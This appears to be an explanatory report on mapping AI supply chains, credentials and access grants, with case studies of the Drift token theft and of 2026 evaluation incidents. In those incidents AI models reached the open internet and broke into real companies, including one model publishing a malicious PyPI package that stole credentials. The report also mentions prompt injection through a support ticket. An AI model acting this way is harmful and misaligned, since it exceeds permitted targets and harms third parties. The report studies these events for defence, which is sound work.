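# Mapping the components and access rights of an AI system across its suppliers

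## What an AI system consists of and why no single party sees all of it

An AI system is one or more models together with the data, software, infrastructure, tools and credentials they need to do a job. Few organisations make all of this themselves. A shop that wants a customer chatbot will usually buy the application from one firm, which rents a language model from a second and servers from a third. The chatbot will read order records that the shop keeps with a fourth. Mapping such a system means listing its parts, who runs each of them, and which parts can open or change which others. Organisations do this mostly for defence, so that if an attacker takes over one part, they know what else the attacker can reach.

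Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of the whole system. Developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, and the organisation using a model may never learn of those limits. A risk assessment by either party alone can miss the routes by which a break-in spreads.

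### The parties and parts of an invented example

In an invented example, deployer D, a company with a support desk, buys a support assistant from vendor A. When a customer asks a question, A's application searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, sends them with the question to a language model at provider M, and returns the model's answer. The search relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find other texts with a similar meaning. A downloaded this model and runs it itself. A stores the numbers in a document index. A's application also needs the customer's identity and open complaints, so A keeps a store of tokens, digital keys that give access to D's customer records at vendor R and D's tickets at vendor T. The index and the token store are both in A's account at cloud host C.

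| Party (all invented) | Its part of the assistant | What it can see from there |
|---|---|---|
| D, the deployer | The support desk, and the data that D keeps at R and T | Its contract with A, and the approvals its own staff gave at R and T |
| A, vendor of the assistant | Application, embedding model, document index, token store | Its own code and its account at C; of M's model, only what goes in and comes out |
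| M, model provider | Language model | Text that arrives from A, perhaps without D's name on it |
| C, cloud host | The account that holds the index and the tokens | That A stores data there, but not what the tokens open |
| R, vendor of the customer database | D's customer records | That an application with D's approval reads them, but not where A keeps the token |
| T, vendor of the ticket system | D's tickets | That an application with D's approval reads them, but not where A keeps the token |

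### Components, suppliers and credentials

A component is any separately identifiable part of an AI system, including a service that someone else runs. M's language model is thus a component of D's assistant, although D will never hold a copy of it. D is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and bears the consequences of a compromise. A supplier is any organisation that provides or operates a component, directly or through another supplier. M, C and the publisher of the embedding model are therefore all suppliers of D, even though D has signed nothing with M or C. Legal writers do not all use "deployer" in the same way. Reed and colleagues call an organisation in D's position the "user" and keep "deployer" for a firm like A, but they note that the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for D.

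Some AI systems only produce text, while others, called agents, choose and carry out actions by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up this order" or "issue a refund". A person sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it and may bring in other AI systems to help. A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools or data, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software.

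The tokens in the invented example are OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act in another on behalf of a user or organisation without a password. An administrator at D logs in to R and, on a consent screen, allows A's assistant to read the customer records. R then issues a token to A, and A's application presents it with each request. Anyone who copies the token can usually do the same until it expires or R cancels it. The administrator's approval creates an access grant, which is a single recorded permission specifying who or what may take which action on which resource. One token can carry several access grants.

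A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of the components of a piece of software and their relationships. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a joint guideline from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in thirteen other countries, describes it as a nested list of ingredients, since a component can have components of its own. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the SBOM to models, datasets and other AI components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls this an "SBOM for AI" and has agreed on voluntary minimum contents for it. ANSSI, the French member agency, describes it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as a map of the supply chain, the components and their dependencies.

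### Why a list of parts is not a list of permissions

With a list of parts, D can find out whether a known flaw affects it. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a widely used software library. Under CISA's standard for a good SBOM, a recipient who doesn't find the library on the list should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them.

Suppose that no component has a flaw, but a thief copies the tokens from A's account. Every part still has the right name and version, and every hash (a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) still matches, yet the thief can read D's customer records. To know in advance that this could happen, D needs a list of permissions. CISA's fields for a component don't include one. They cover its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash and dependencies. The 2021 edition had an element called "access controls", but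 it concerned who may read the SBOM, and the new edition has folded it into the advice on delivery.

The dependency field is no substitute either. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another, which is different from what a component is permitted to do. In the invented example, A's application cannot work without the embedding model, but the model needs no right to open anything belonging to D. A token may also allow A to delete records that the assistant never has any reason to delete. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gets somewhat closer by asking for the system's data flows, including the outside services it calls. But data flows show only what moves when the system runs normally, and an assistant that reads one ticket at a time may use a token that opens all of them.

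A list of permissions has the opposite gap. D could learn from it that A's application is allowed to read customer records, but not that the application contains an outdated library that could let an intruder in. A complete picture requires both lists and a way to match their entries.

### The accountability horizon

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described the difficulty of holding anyone to account for a computer system made by many people as a problem of "many hands". Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since changed. A software firm used to take in parts from elsewhere and ship one finished product. Today each organisation tends to run its part on its own machines and sell access to it. The final product is therefore a chain of separately controlled services linked by data flows, and usually nobody is in charge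 of the whole chain.

From this they derive what they call the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with in turn, but it usually cannot see any further. Its information is incomplete even about the parties it can name. In the invented example, D knows A and may have heard of M and C, but D is unlikely to know which cloud M itself runs on or which firm labelled M's training data. In the other direction, M may know A but nothing about D.

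To judge the risk of an AI system, someone has to know both how its makers produced it and what it is for in a particular setting. The provider knows how the system was produced but cannot foresee the many settings in which it will be used, while the customer knows its own setting but cannot see how the system was produced. In many cases, therefore, no actor knows enough about both, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to governing such systems. This conclusion seems premature, because the argument shows that an assessment based on one party's knowledge will have gaps but leaves open how much the parties could find out by pooling what they know. Cobbe and colleagues themselves mention ways to see more of the supply chain, including tracking data flows between organisations and legal duties to disclose arrangements, though they expect none of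 this to be easy. Reed and colleagues start from much the same facts but conclude, more mildly, that the organisation using the system should remain primarily responsible, with others sharing responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

One company can appear at several points in a chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe a chain where a single provider hosts one firm's AI service, supplies an AI service to another firm, and also hosts the application that uses both. A map that shows these roles as unrelated will understate what happens when that provider fails. Chains also change from one run to the next. A service that detects a face in a video may pass the picture to a second service for identification, and a third may then raise an alarm, but if there is no face in the picture, the second and third do not run. Agents will presumably make chains vary more,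 because an agent picks its tools as it goes.

An organisation can be harmed by events beyond its horizon, which is the limit of what it can see. In the invented example, D cannot see into C, but a break-in to A's account at C would still expose D's records at R.

### How much organisations can see

Cobbe and colleagues reasoned from the structure of the market and did not measure how much any party could see. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, tried to measure this, with support from a public-private laboratory for AI security research. It combined desk research, a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, and a September 2025 workshop with 17 people from 10 organisations, held under rules that kept contributions anonymous. The participants came from government,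 defence, finance, security and technology firms, among others.

The white paper repeatedly finds that organisations deploying AI systems increasingly rely on components and services outside their direct control, such as open-source libraries, cloud infrastructure and third-party AI models. It links this reliance to difficulty tracing where components come from, maintaining security controls and settling who is accountable. Of the participants, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

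The percentages correspond to 14 and 5 of the 18 people who answered the survey, so two different answers would move the first figure by 11 points. Some organisations supplied more than one respondent, and the Oxford centre itself was among them, as were large suppliers such as Microsoft and Cisco. People who take part in an exercise on AI supply chain security may be more aware than most of what they cannot see, or better placed to see it, so the results could be biased in either direction. A survey at a single date also cannot show that reliance is growing, so that finding is better read as the participants' shared impression. The study is reasonable evidence that well-resourced organisations with security staff have this problem, but it cannot support an estimate of how many organisations do.

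The list of eleven "grey zones", where control or accountability is split or unclear, is perhaps the more useful product. They include models that customers can use only as a cloud service, outside firms that collect and label data, plug-ins that agents use, and AI tools that staff adopt without telling anyone. Several are also among the causes below.

### Why the knowledge is divided

The first cause is specialisation. It is cheaper for one firm to train models, another to run data centres and a third to write support software than for each to do everything. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model providers and maps a network of about 9,700 organisations. It uses a language model to extract their relationships from more than 13,000 documents, found through automated searches of news articles, press releases and company blogs. Excluding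 organisations with fewer than three entries removes more than half of the network, and private deals do not appear, so the map is a better guide to the size of the industry's division of labour than to any one firm's suppliers. Resale then hides the specialists from the buyer. Cobbe and colleagues cite copywriting software that repackages OpenAI's GPT-3, and exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A university that lists its purchases will record the exam-monitoring software and its seller, but not Amazon.

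Many models are available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send an input and get back an output. In the invented example, A never holds M's model as a file, so it cannot inspect the model or compute its hash. A also may not notice when M replaces the model with an updated version. Ngo, who works at Microsoft, warns that an AIBOM for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, a version number and a file hash. For a model behind an API, even the hash has to come from the provider. Under CISA's rule, an SBOM author who cannot access the file marks the hash as unknown.

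Suppliers also keep secrets on purpose. A model's training data may be valuable or contain patient records, and its lineage, the earlier models or datasets from which it derives, can be embarrassing or commercially sensitive. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released a model named Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out after Kimi employees examined the model; eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the connection and said that only about a quarter of the work behind the model came from the base. The case involved no break-in and no reported harm, but a customer who had filled in the lineage field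 of an AIBOM from Cursor's launch announcement would have got it wrong and had no reason to suspect an error.

The same case shows that suppliers have suppliers. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's customers were invoiced by one company but relied on at least two more, and Fireworks AI presumably has suppliers of its own. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as "providers all the way down", because specialist AI firms mostly rent their infrastructure from a larger one. A contract binds only the two parties who signed it, so the deployer normally has a right to question only its direct supplier, not the companies further up the chain.

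Permissions also divide knowledge among the parties, because the party that grants a permission is often not the one that stores it. In the invented example, D approves the access, R issues the token and records that it did so, A stores the token, and C runs the storage. D can look up at R which applications it has approved, but not how A protects the token, which of A's employees can read it, or whether an old backup holds a copy. These facts determine how easily a thief can get in, as customers of the chat product Drift learned in 2025 when attackers stole the tokens Drift held for them.

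Knowledge of the system is also split up within the deployer. At the invented company D, procurement has the contract with A. The legal department has a data-protection agreement whose annex may well name M and C. A support manager clicked "approve" at R and T, and an engineer may remember which boxes were ticked. The security team has the login records and perhaps none of this other information. Each has something the others need, but nobody is responsible for combining it. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe a harder case, in which staff start using an AI tool or set up a trial project without official approval, so no department has a record of it. The white paper has no figure for how often this happens. D can at least close this gap without asking anyone outside the company.

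Even if every party shared all it knew, some risks would be missed. Reed and colleagues observe that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks come only from the combination of parts and stay invisible until the system is in use. Cobbe and colleagues add that suppliers may have tested their components against different threats, so their separate assurances do not amount to an assurance for the whole system. Suppose, in the invented example, that M has honestly tested its model and A has honestly tested its code. A stranger sends D a support ticket with text that reads like an instruction to the assistant. Whether this causes a leak or only a nuisance depends on how M's model treats such text, what A's software lets the model do next, and how much access D's token gives at R.

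## Incidents in which nobody held the whole picture

A map of an AI system can help people find and close a dangerous route before a break-in, or help responders work out afterwards where the intruder could have gone. How it would have helped in a real case depends on what each party knew and what nobody had written down. When a thief took tokens from the chat agent Drift in 2025, most of the necessary facts existed, but different companies held them.

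### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift belongs to the software company Salesloft and serves sales and marketing teams. Customers connect it to other products, such as Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. Each connection, or integration, uses an OAuth token that Drift holds. A Drift customer was therefore in much the same position as deployer D in the invented example, with Salesloft as vendor A and Salesforce as R.

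The break-in began months before anyone used a token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which Salesloft later published. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder downloaded material, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift applications, then got into Drift's cloud account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' tokens.

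Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the use of the tokens against Salesforce to at least 8–18 August. The thief exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft issued its first alert on 20 August and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, had little to add until Google published its report six days later. The stated scope of the theft then changed quickly.

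| Date in 2025 | What the companies said about the scope |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft reports a security issue and says it has revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google describes the theft from Salesforce; Salesloft has indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection are safe |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief also used tokens for Drift Email, and advises all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
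| 7 September | Salesloft says the thief took tokens for customers' "technology integrations" from Drift's AWS account |

Establishing the correct scope thus took 20 days from the first known use of a token and eight days from the first alert. The thief read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, the second day of the campaign, and Google confirmed this 19 days later.

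The reported number of victims also changed. Salesforce first referred to a "small number of customers". Google then told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations, while CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reported "up to 700" affected customers. In early September The Hacker News put the number of companies that had confirmed an impact at 22. The larger figure counts organisations that the thief may have reached, and the smaller one counts those that investigated and disclosed an impact, so neither is the number that lost data. Salesforce's phrase may have been fair as a share of all its customers, but customers couldn't tell from it whether they were affected.

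Google's advice to Drift's customers indicates who held which fact. A customer could find its own list of integrations on a settings page in Drift. Its Salesforce logs recorded what the Drift connection had done, but Google told customers to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries. Google supplied the internet addresses and program names that customers could use to recognise the thief. Salesloft ran the account the tokens came from. Only the customer could say what its stolen support cases contained, such as a password somebody had typed into one.

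On 20 August nobody had yet said where the thief had got the tokens. If they came from a store that served every integration, the thief could have taken tokens for other services as well as Salesforce. Cyber Daily reports that Salesloft asked Mandiant, among other things, to verify the separation between the Drift and Salesloft environments, so Salesloft seems to have been unsure of its own layout. A current list of access grants should show whether the two are separate, although even a company with such a list would want an independent check after a break-in. After the September update, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or what the intruder did in its environment.

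Giving customers a complete map would probably not have prevented this theft. It would have shown them that Drift held a token to their records, which most of them presumably knew, but it would not have kept an intruder out of Salesloft's GitHub account. Some customers might have used it to narrow what the token allowed or to cancel connections they no longer used. A map at Salesloft might have done more if it had revealed a route from the source code to the token store, but Salesloft has not published enough to establish whether such a route existed on 8 August or how the thief found it.

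A customer with a record of all its Drift connections could, however, have responded by cancelling every one of them on 20 August. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens only after its own finding, so they apparently kept working for about eight days after the first alert. Revoking them earlier would have stopped the thief from reading more mail, although it could not have protected what the thief had already read. The customer would also have had to doubt Salesloft's indication that only Salesforce connections were involved, and a record of where the tokens were stored would have given it good reason to do so.

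Few maps would have contained the next step. A password in a support case opens another system, but no administrator approved that access on a consent screen and no settings page lists it. The thief was looking for such passwords and keys. A customer that followed only its recorded access grants would have stopped at Salesforce and missed the AWS account whose key was in a ticket.

### Open internet in Irregular's test networks

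Irregular is an Israeli firm that had about 35 employees in 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It builds simulated computer networks in which AI companies test how well their new models can hack. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a made-up organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026 some of these networks had a live connection to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real companies' systems. The AI companies supplied the models and Irregular ran the networks, so Irregular controlled whether a machine in the test could connect to the outside.

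Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which Anthropic believed. But Anthropic also calls the cause a misconfiguration and says neither company knew of it until July.

Anyone drawing up a map needs different checks to catch a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration. Suppose Anthropic expected a sealed network while Irregular thought Anthropic wanted an open one. If each company had written down its assumption, comparing the two notes would have exposed the conflict. But if both expected a sealed network and somebody failed to seal it, the notes would have matched and still been wrong, and only trying to connect to the internet from inside the network would have revealed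 the error.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, is consistent with either version. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which sounds like a configuration error. But it also says that realistic tests sometimes require controlled access, so an open network was not in itself abnormal. To prevent further misunderstandings, Irregular plans to work with its customers to document each test's set-up and assumptions.

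The other customers' statements make a configuration error more likely than a misunderstanding. OpenAI (2026) says that its tests at Irregular were also meant to be isolated and that its models, too, were wrongly told they had no internet access. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says that Google also expected isolation. Three customers are unlikely to have independently misunderstood the same supplier in the same way. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day. His statement does not establish whether anyone had given Irregular a written requirement to configure them.

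The models' beliefs are harder to establish. Anthropic first reported that Claude had read that there was no internet access and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the strong form of this claim because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a full replica, although most of its evidence suggested otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had described their network access correctly.

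No party noticed the open connection from its traffic. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found six that affected three organisations, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July and Google in late July, and Meta also says it learned of its case from Irregular. Each AI company could see only its own tests. Only Irregular could see that several customers had used the same faulty environment, but it did not know about the fault until a customer pointed it out.

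Anthropic seemed to have established the scope of the incidents after a day's work, but its search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they revealed a fourth incident, which dated from January. This brought the total to seven runs, the oldest of which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further case as severe. It had to search so widely because it had no reliable record of which runs had taken place on a connected network, which would presumably have let it look them up.

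Irregular and Anthropic also count the incidents differently. Irregular says that all the public disclosures came from one evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents", whereas Anthropic says that its first three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. His distinction matters for a map because the supplier can work out what to repair from the shared cause, but whom it has to warn depends on the number of scenarios and victims.

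The public record does not make clear whether anybody was supposed to check. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a letter asking whether it had verified its partner's environment. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone collected the network logs or who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes close to an answer. In it, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself, and that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Irregular says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the trouble tended to start hundreds of steps into a run.

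One correct entry about network access would probably have prevented the harm in this case, which cannot be said of the Drift theft. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network. But the entry would have had to come from a test of the connection. If the two companies had filled in the map from what they believed, they would have wrongly entered "no internet access", and everyone would have been falsely reassured.

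A case at the UK's AI Security Institute suggests how much faster an operator can respond when it knows that the connection is open. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access for tests that began on 25 July. Models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the permitted targets, monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since the institute's monitoring may have been better for reasons unrelated to the network setting. Knowing about the connection also didn't prevent the problem, because the instructions had not explained how the models could use it.

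The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had a different cause. According to OpenAI, the models gained internet access by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. Because the causes differed, ComplexDiscovery (2026) warns against reading the summer's disclosures as one repeated failure. It also cites a test at the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which the list of permitted connections was too broad. An accurate map of OpenAI's permissions would have shown no route to the internet, because the route ran through a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. OpenAI could still have used the map to see what the models would be able to reach if the barrier to the internet failed.

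### A malicious package and the machines that installed it

A developer who installs a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for the programming language Python, also gets any other packages it needs. In the invented example, A's application might use a library for reading documents, which uses a second library for unpacking files. If an intruder tampered with the second library, A would run the intruder's code, and quite possibly nobody at A or D would have heard of that library.

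One of the Irregular incidents partly illustrates this. It involved a newly created package, not a tampered version of one that people already trusted, and Anthropic does not describe it as reaching anyone through a hidden dependency of an AI product. The attacker was an AI model, and Anthropic had its complete transcript, so the company could describe firsthand how the package spread.

During a test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's new developers that named a nonexistent PyPI package. The model published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, so that anyone following the instructions would install it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The malicious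 code sent out the security company's credentials, which the model used to get into more of that company's systems, including a database.

The security company knew that its scanner ran unknown packages, but Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. PyPI's operators could remove the package from the registry, but this did not affect credentials that had already left a customer's machine. The transcript recorded what the model did with those credentials, but nobody at Anthropic read it until the review in July. Anthropic's report does not date the upload, so readers cannot work out the length of the delay. The report also describes only one of the 15 systems. On the day of the report, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered.

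A list of components would not have helped the security company much beforehand, because a scanner exists to run packages that nobody has listed yet. A list of access grants might have prevented the worse part of the damage by showing in one place that the machine ran code from strangers and held credentials for other systems. Someone would still have had to read the list with that danger in mind and move the credentials off the machine.

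A list of components matters more when a dependency is hidden, but it has to be made at the right time. Suppose, in the invented example, that A installed the tampered unpacking library during the one hour the registry offered it. A's SBOM from the month before would name the earlier version, and the one from the month after might name the repaired version. To know whether the library had affected it, A would need a record of what it installed that day. With that record, A could answer a question from D within minutes. The record would not have kept the library out, because the file's hash would have matched the registry's at the time.

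The registry is also a supplier, though few deployers would think to list it. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents hacked RubyGems, the equivalent registry for Ruby, in May 2026, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

### What case reports cannot show

These incidents are public because somebody found and disclosed them, not always willingly. Google learned of its case in late July and decided not to disclose it publicly because the break-ins had caused no harm. It confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as having been one of the last AI labs without a disclosed lapse. Anthropic might not have looked for incidents without OpenAI's disclosure, and Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* points out that OpenAI's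 case surfaced because the victim found it first. An unknown number of similar failures presumably remain undisclosed because companies never looked for them or never reported them.

The reports therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, even where they contain numbers that look like one. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular gives a figure of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Both figures measure how often a model attacked something real on one supplier's faulty networks, but a deployer would want to know how often a network is faulty. The result also depends heavily on the denominator. Seven runs out of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned later would be about one in 69 million, because most of those transcripts had little to do with the problem. After the first two companies had come forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler commented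 that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. More companies have reported since, but four of them were customers of the same testing firm, so their cases are better evidence about that firm than about the industry.

The companies also have a stake in the reports they write. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' behaviour within weeks and, to its credit, said so. Irregular offered three explanations for why a fictional company in one test had the name of a real one: a human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the chance that new domains appear after a test is designed. Woodward noted that only one of these could be the actual cause and that Irregular had not said which. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this investigation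 is separate from METR's November 2026 report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

Judgements about what a map would have changed, including those above, also benefit from hindsight. The thief's route is easy to find on a map once it is known. A large company's map would contain thousands of routes, most of which no intruder will ever use, and in July 2025 a security team would have had to pick out the one through the Drift token.

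The reports also do not compare organisations that had maps with organisations that did not. Google as a company escaped the Drift theft because it was not a Drift customer, which has nothing to do with how well it had mapped its suppliers. The theft would have allowed a good comparison, because it exposed several hundred organisations to the same thief in the same ten days. Someone could have asked each of them whether it had a list of its integrations on 20 August and how long it then took to cancel the remaining tokens.

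## Setting the boundary and finding the components

Before a company can list the integrations and other components of an AI system, it has to decide what belongs on the list, because the connections have no natural end. In the invented example, D's assistant depends on M's model, which runs on servers that M rents, and those servers contain chips that few factories can make. Cen and colleagues follow the chain beyond the chip factories. They count an organisation as upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work, so their map also includes investors and universities. That scope suits a study of who holds power in the industry, but D wants to know who could leak its customers' records, and the names of M's investors would not help with that.

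### From a harm to a boundary

D can get a usable boundary by starting from a harm and working outward. Suppose, in the invented example, that the harm is a stranger reading D's customer records. D first follows the data. The records go from R through A's application to M's model, and the token for accessing them is stored in A's account at C, so R, A, M and C are all inside the boundary.

D then follows commands, meaning anything that can change what these parties' software does. A's developers can rewrite the application, and so can the publisher of any library it loads, since the library runs with the application's permissions. A customer can influence the model by writing a ticket, because the assistant reads tickets. This brings in T, through which a stranger's text arrives.

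D has to stop mapping somewhere, and it should write down its rule for where to stop. It could decide to leave out any party that holds no customer records, has no credentials to access them, and cannot change software that handles them. This rule would exclude the firm that labelled M's training data, even though a saboteur there could have taught the model to leak records at a signal. D may accept that risk, but the written rule lets a critic see that D has left it out. If D cannot find out which cloud M runs on, it should record that cloud as a known unknown, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the gap for the end of the chain.

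Simpler rules are easier to apply, but each has its own blind spot. The table applies three of them to the invented assistant.

| Where D stops | What D lists | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At direct suppliers | A, R and T | Low, because D has the contracts | M, and the account at C that holds the tokens |
| At anything that can change outputs | A, R, T, M, C, the embedding model, M's training data and the people who labelled it | Very high, because training data can come from all over the internet | Places that only store or copy data, such as an old backup of the tokens |
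| At anything that can reach sensitive data | A, R, T, M, C, and any backup or log that holds records or tokens | High, because mostly the suppliers know who has access | People and parts that can do harm without seeing a record |

A list of direct suppliers is a reasonable goal for the first week, but the mapping needs to go further. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that intermediaries can make AI supply chains considerably more complex. If Drift's customers had listed only their direct suppliers, they would have included Salesloft but not the AWS account from which the thief took their tokens.

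Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, draw the boundary around everyone who influences the system's final output, including those who host models or collect data. In one of their examples, this extends to the owners of individual web pages, because some training datasets are only lists of links. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can register it and put up a different page for the next company that downloads the dataset. No deployer could check the owner of every such page, and Sheh and Geappen ask deployers to go only as deep as their intended use and risk tolerance require. They compare this to buying organic ice cream, where the customer does not personally trace the pesticide on the hay that fed the cow. If a model provider won't disclose what went into its model, the deployer should still learn the model's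 identity and version so that it can watch for reports of problems.

A boundary based on outputs has a more serious gap when the concern is break-ins. It leaves out an old backup of A's token store, which never affects an answer, even though a thief could use the tokens in it to open R. A boundary based on access to sensitive data includes the backup but leaves out the person who writes the help page from which the assistant takes its refund terms. D should therefore choose the boundary according to the harm, using access to data for leaks and influence on outputs for bad advice. An agent that can both read records and issue refunds needs both boundaries. Using both takes less extra work than it may seem, because most components of the invented assistant fall within both.

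### Kinds of component to look for

People who search for components tend to find the kinds they have in mind, so a checklist helps. Sheh and Geappen's checklist covers four kinds: data, models, programs and infrastructure. For each kind, it lists the roles that organisations can have. All four have users and hosts. Data and models also have creators, and data has aggregators, who choose what goes into a collection. Programs and infrastructure have developers, who make them, and integrators, who set them up.

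In the invented example, M created and hosts the language model. A hosts the embedding model, which its publisher created. D created the customer records, and R hosts them. Several companies can also share a role. The roles are useful mainly for working out whom to ask. D would ask A how it set up the application, but only M could explain how it trained the model. Sheh and Geappen leave it to future work to test whether deployers do better with the checklist than without it.

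The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from a project of the standards body OASIS, has similar headings: data, infrastructure, models and applications. It distinguishes between the stage when developers make a model and the stage when others build it into their products, rather than between roles. It is also more specific about the parts of a running assistant, and asks for a record of the input and output filters, the embedding model, the provider of the document index and how that provider isolates its customers from one another. The record should also cover caches (stores of earlier answers), every tool the model can call, and how the parts prove their identity to one another.

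Both checklists put M's language model under models and A's application under programs or applications. They differ on some of the smaller parts of the invented assistant.

| Part | Sheh and Geappen | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | A model | Part of the retrieval infrastructure, with its risks listed under data |
| Safety filter built into M's service | Part of M's model, unless M got it from someone else | A separate element with its own updates |
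| Ticket with hidden instructions | Data, with the stranger as its creator | A threat to the application |

If D records the filter as part of the model and M replaces only the filter, D's record need not change, even though the assistant may now let through text that it used to block. A separate entry for the filter would give D a reason to ask M about changes to it. If D files the embedding model under data, an employee whose job is to check all the models could overlook it.

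The ticket doesn't fit neatly into either list. Sheh and Geappen exclude a user's direct instruction, such as a request for a poem, from the supply chain, but include any material the user adds as context. A ticket is supposed to be material, but its hidden text is written to work as an instruction. It is safest to give each component a single entry with both labels, so that nobody counts it twice or loses it in the wrong category. D also has to add a separate heading for credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions excessive permissions under infrastructure, but someone could work through all four headings of either checklist without listing a single token.

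### Six sources of information

Contracts and invoices are a good place to begin, because they are easy to collect and provide names, prices and an owner for each purchase. A data-protection annex may also name the supplier's own suppliers. But free tools and open-source libraries have no invoices, and a subscription on an employee's expenses may appear only as "software".

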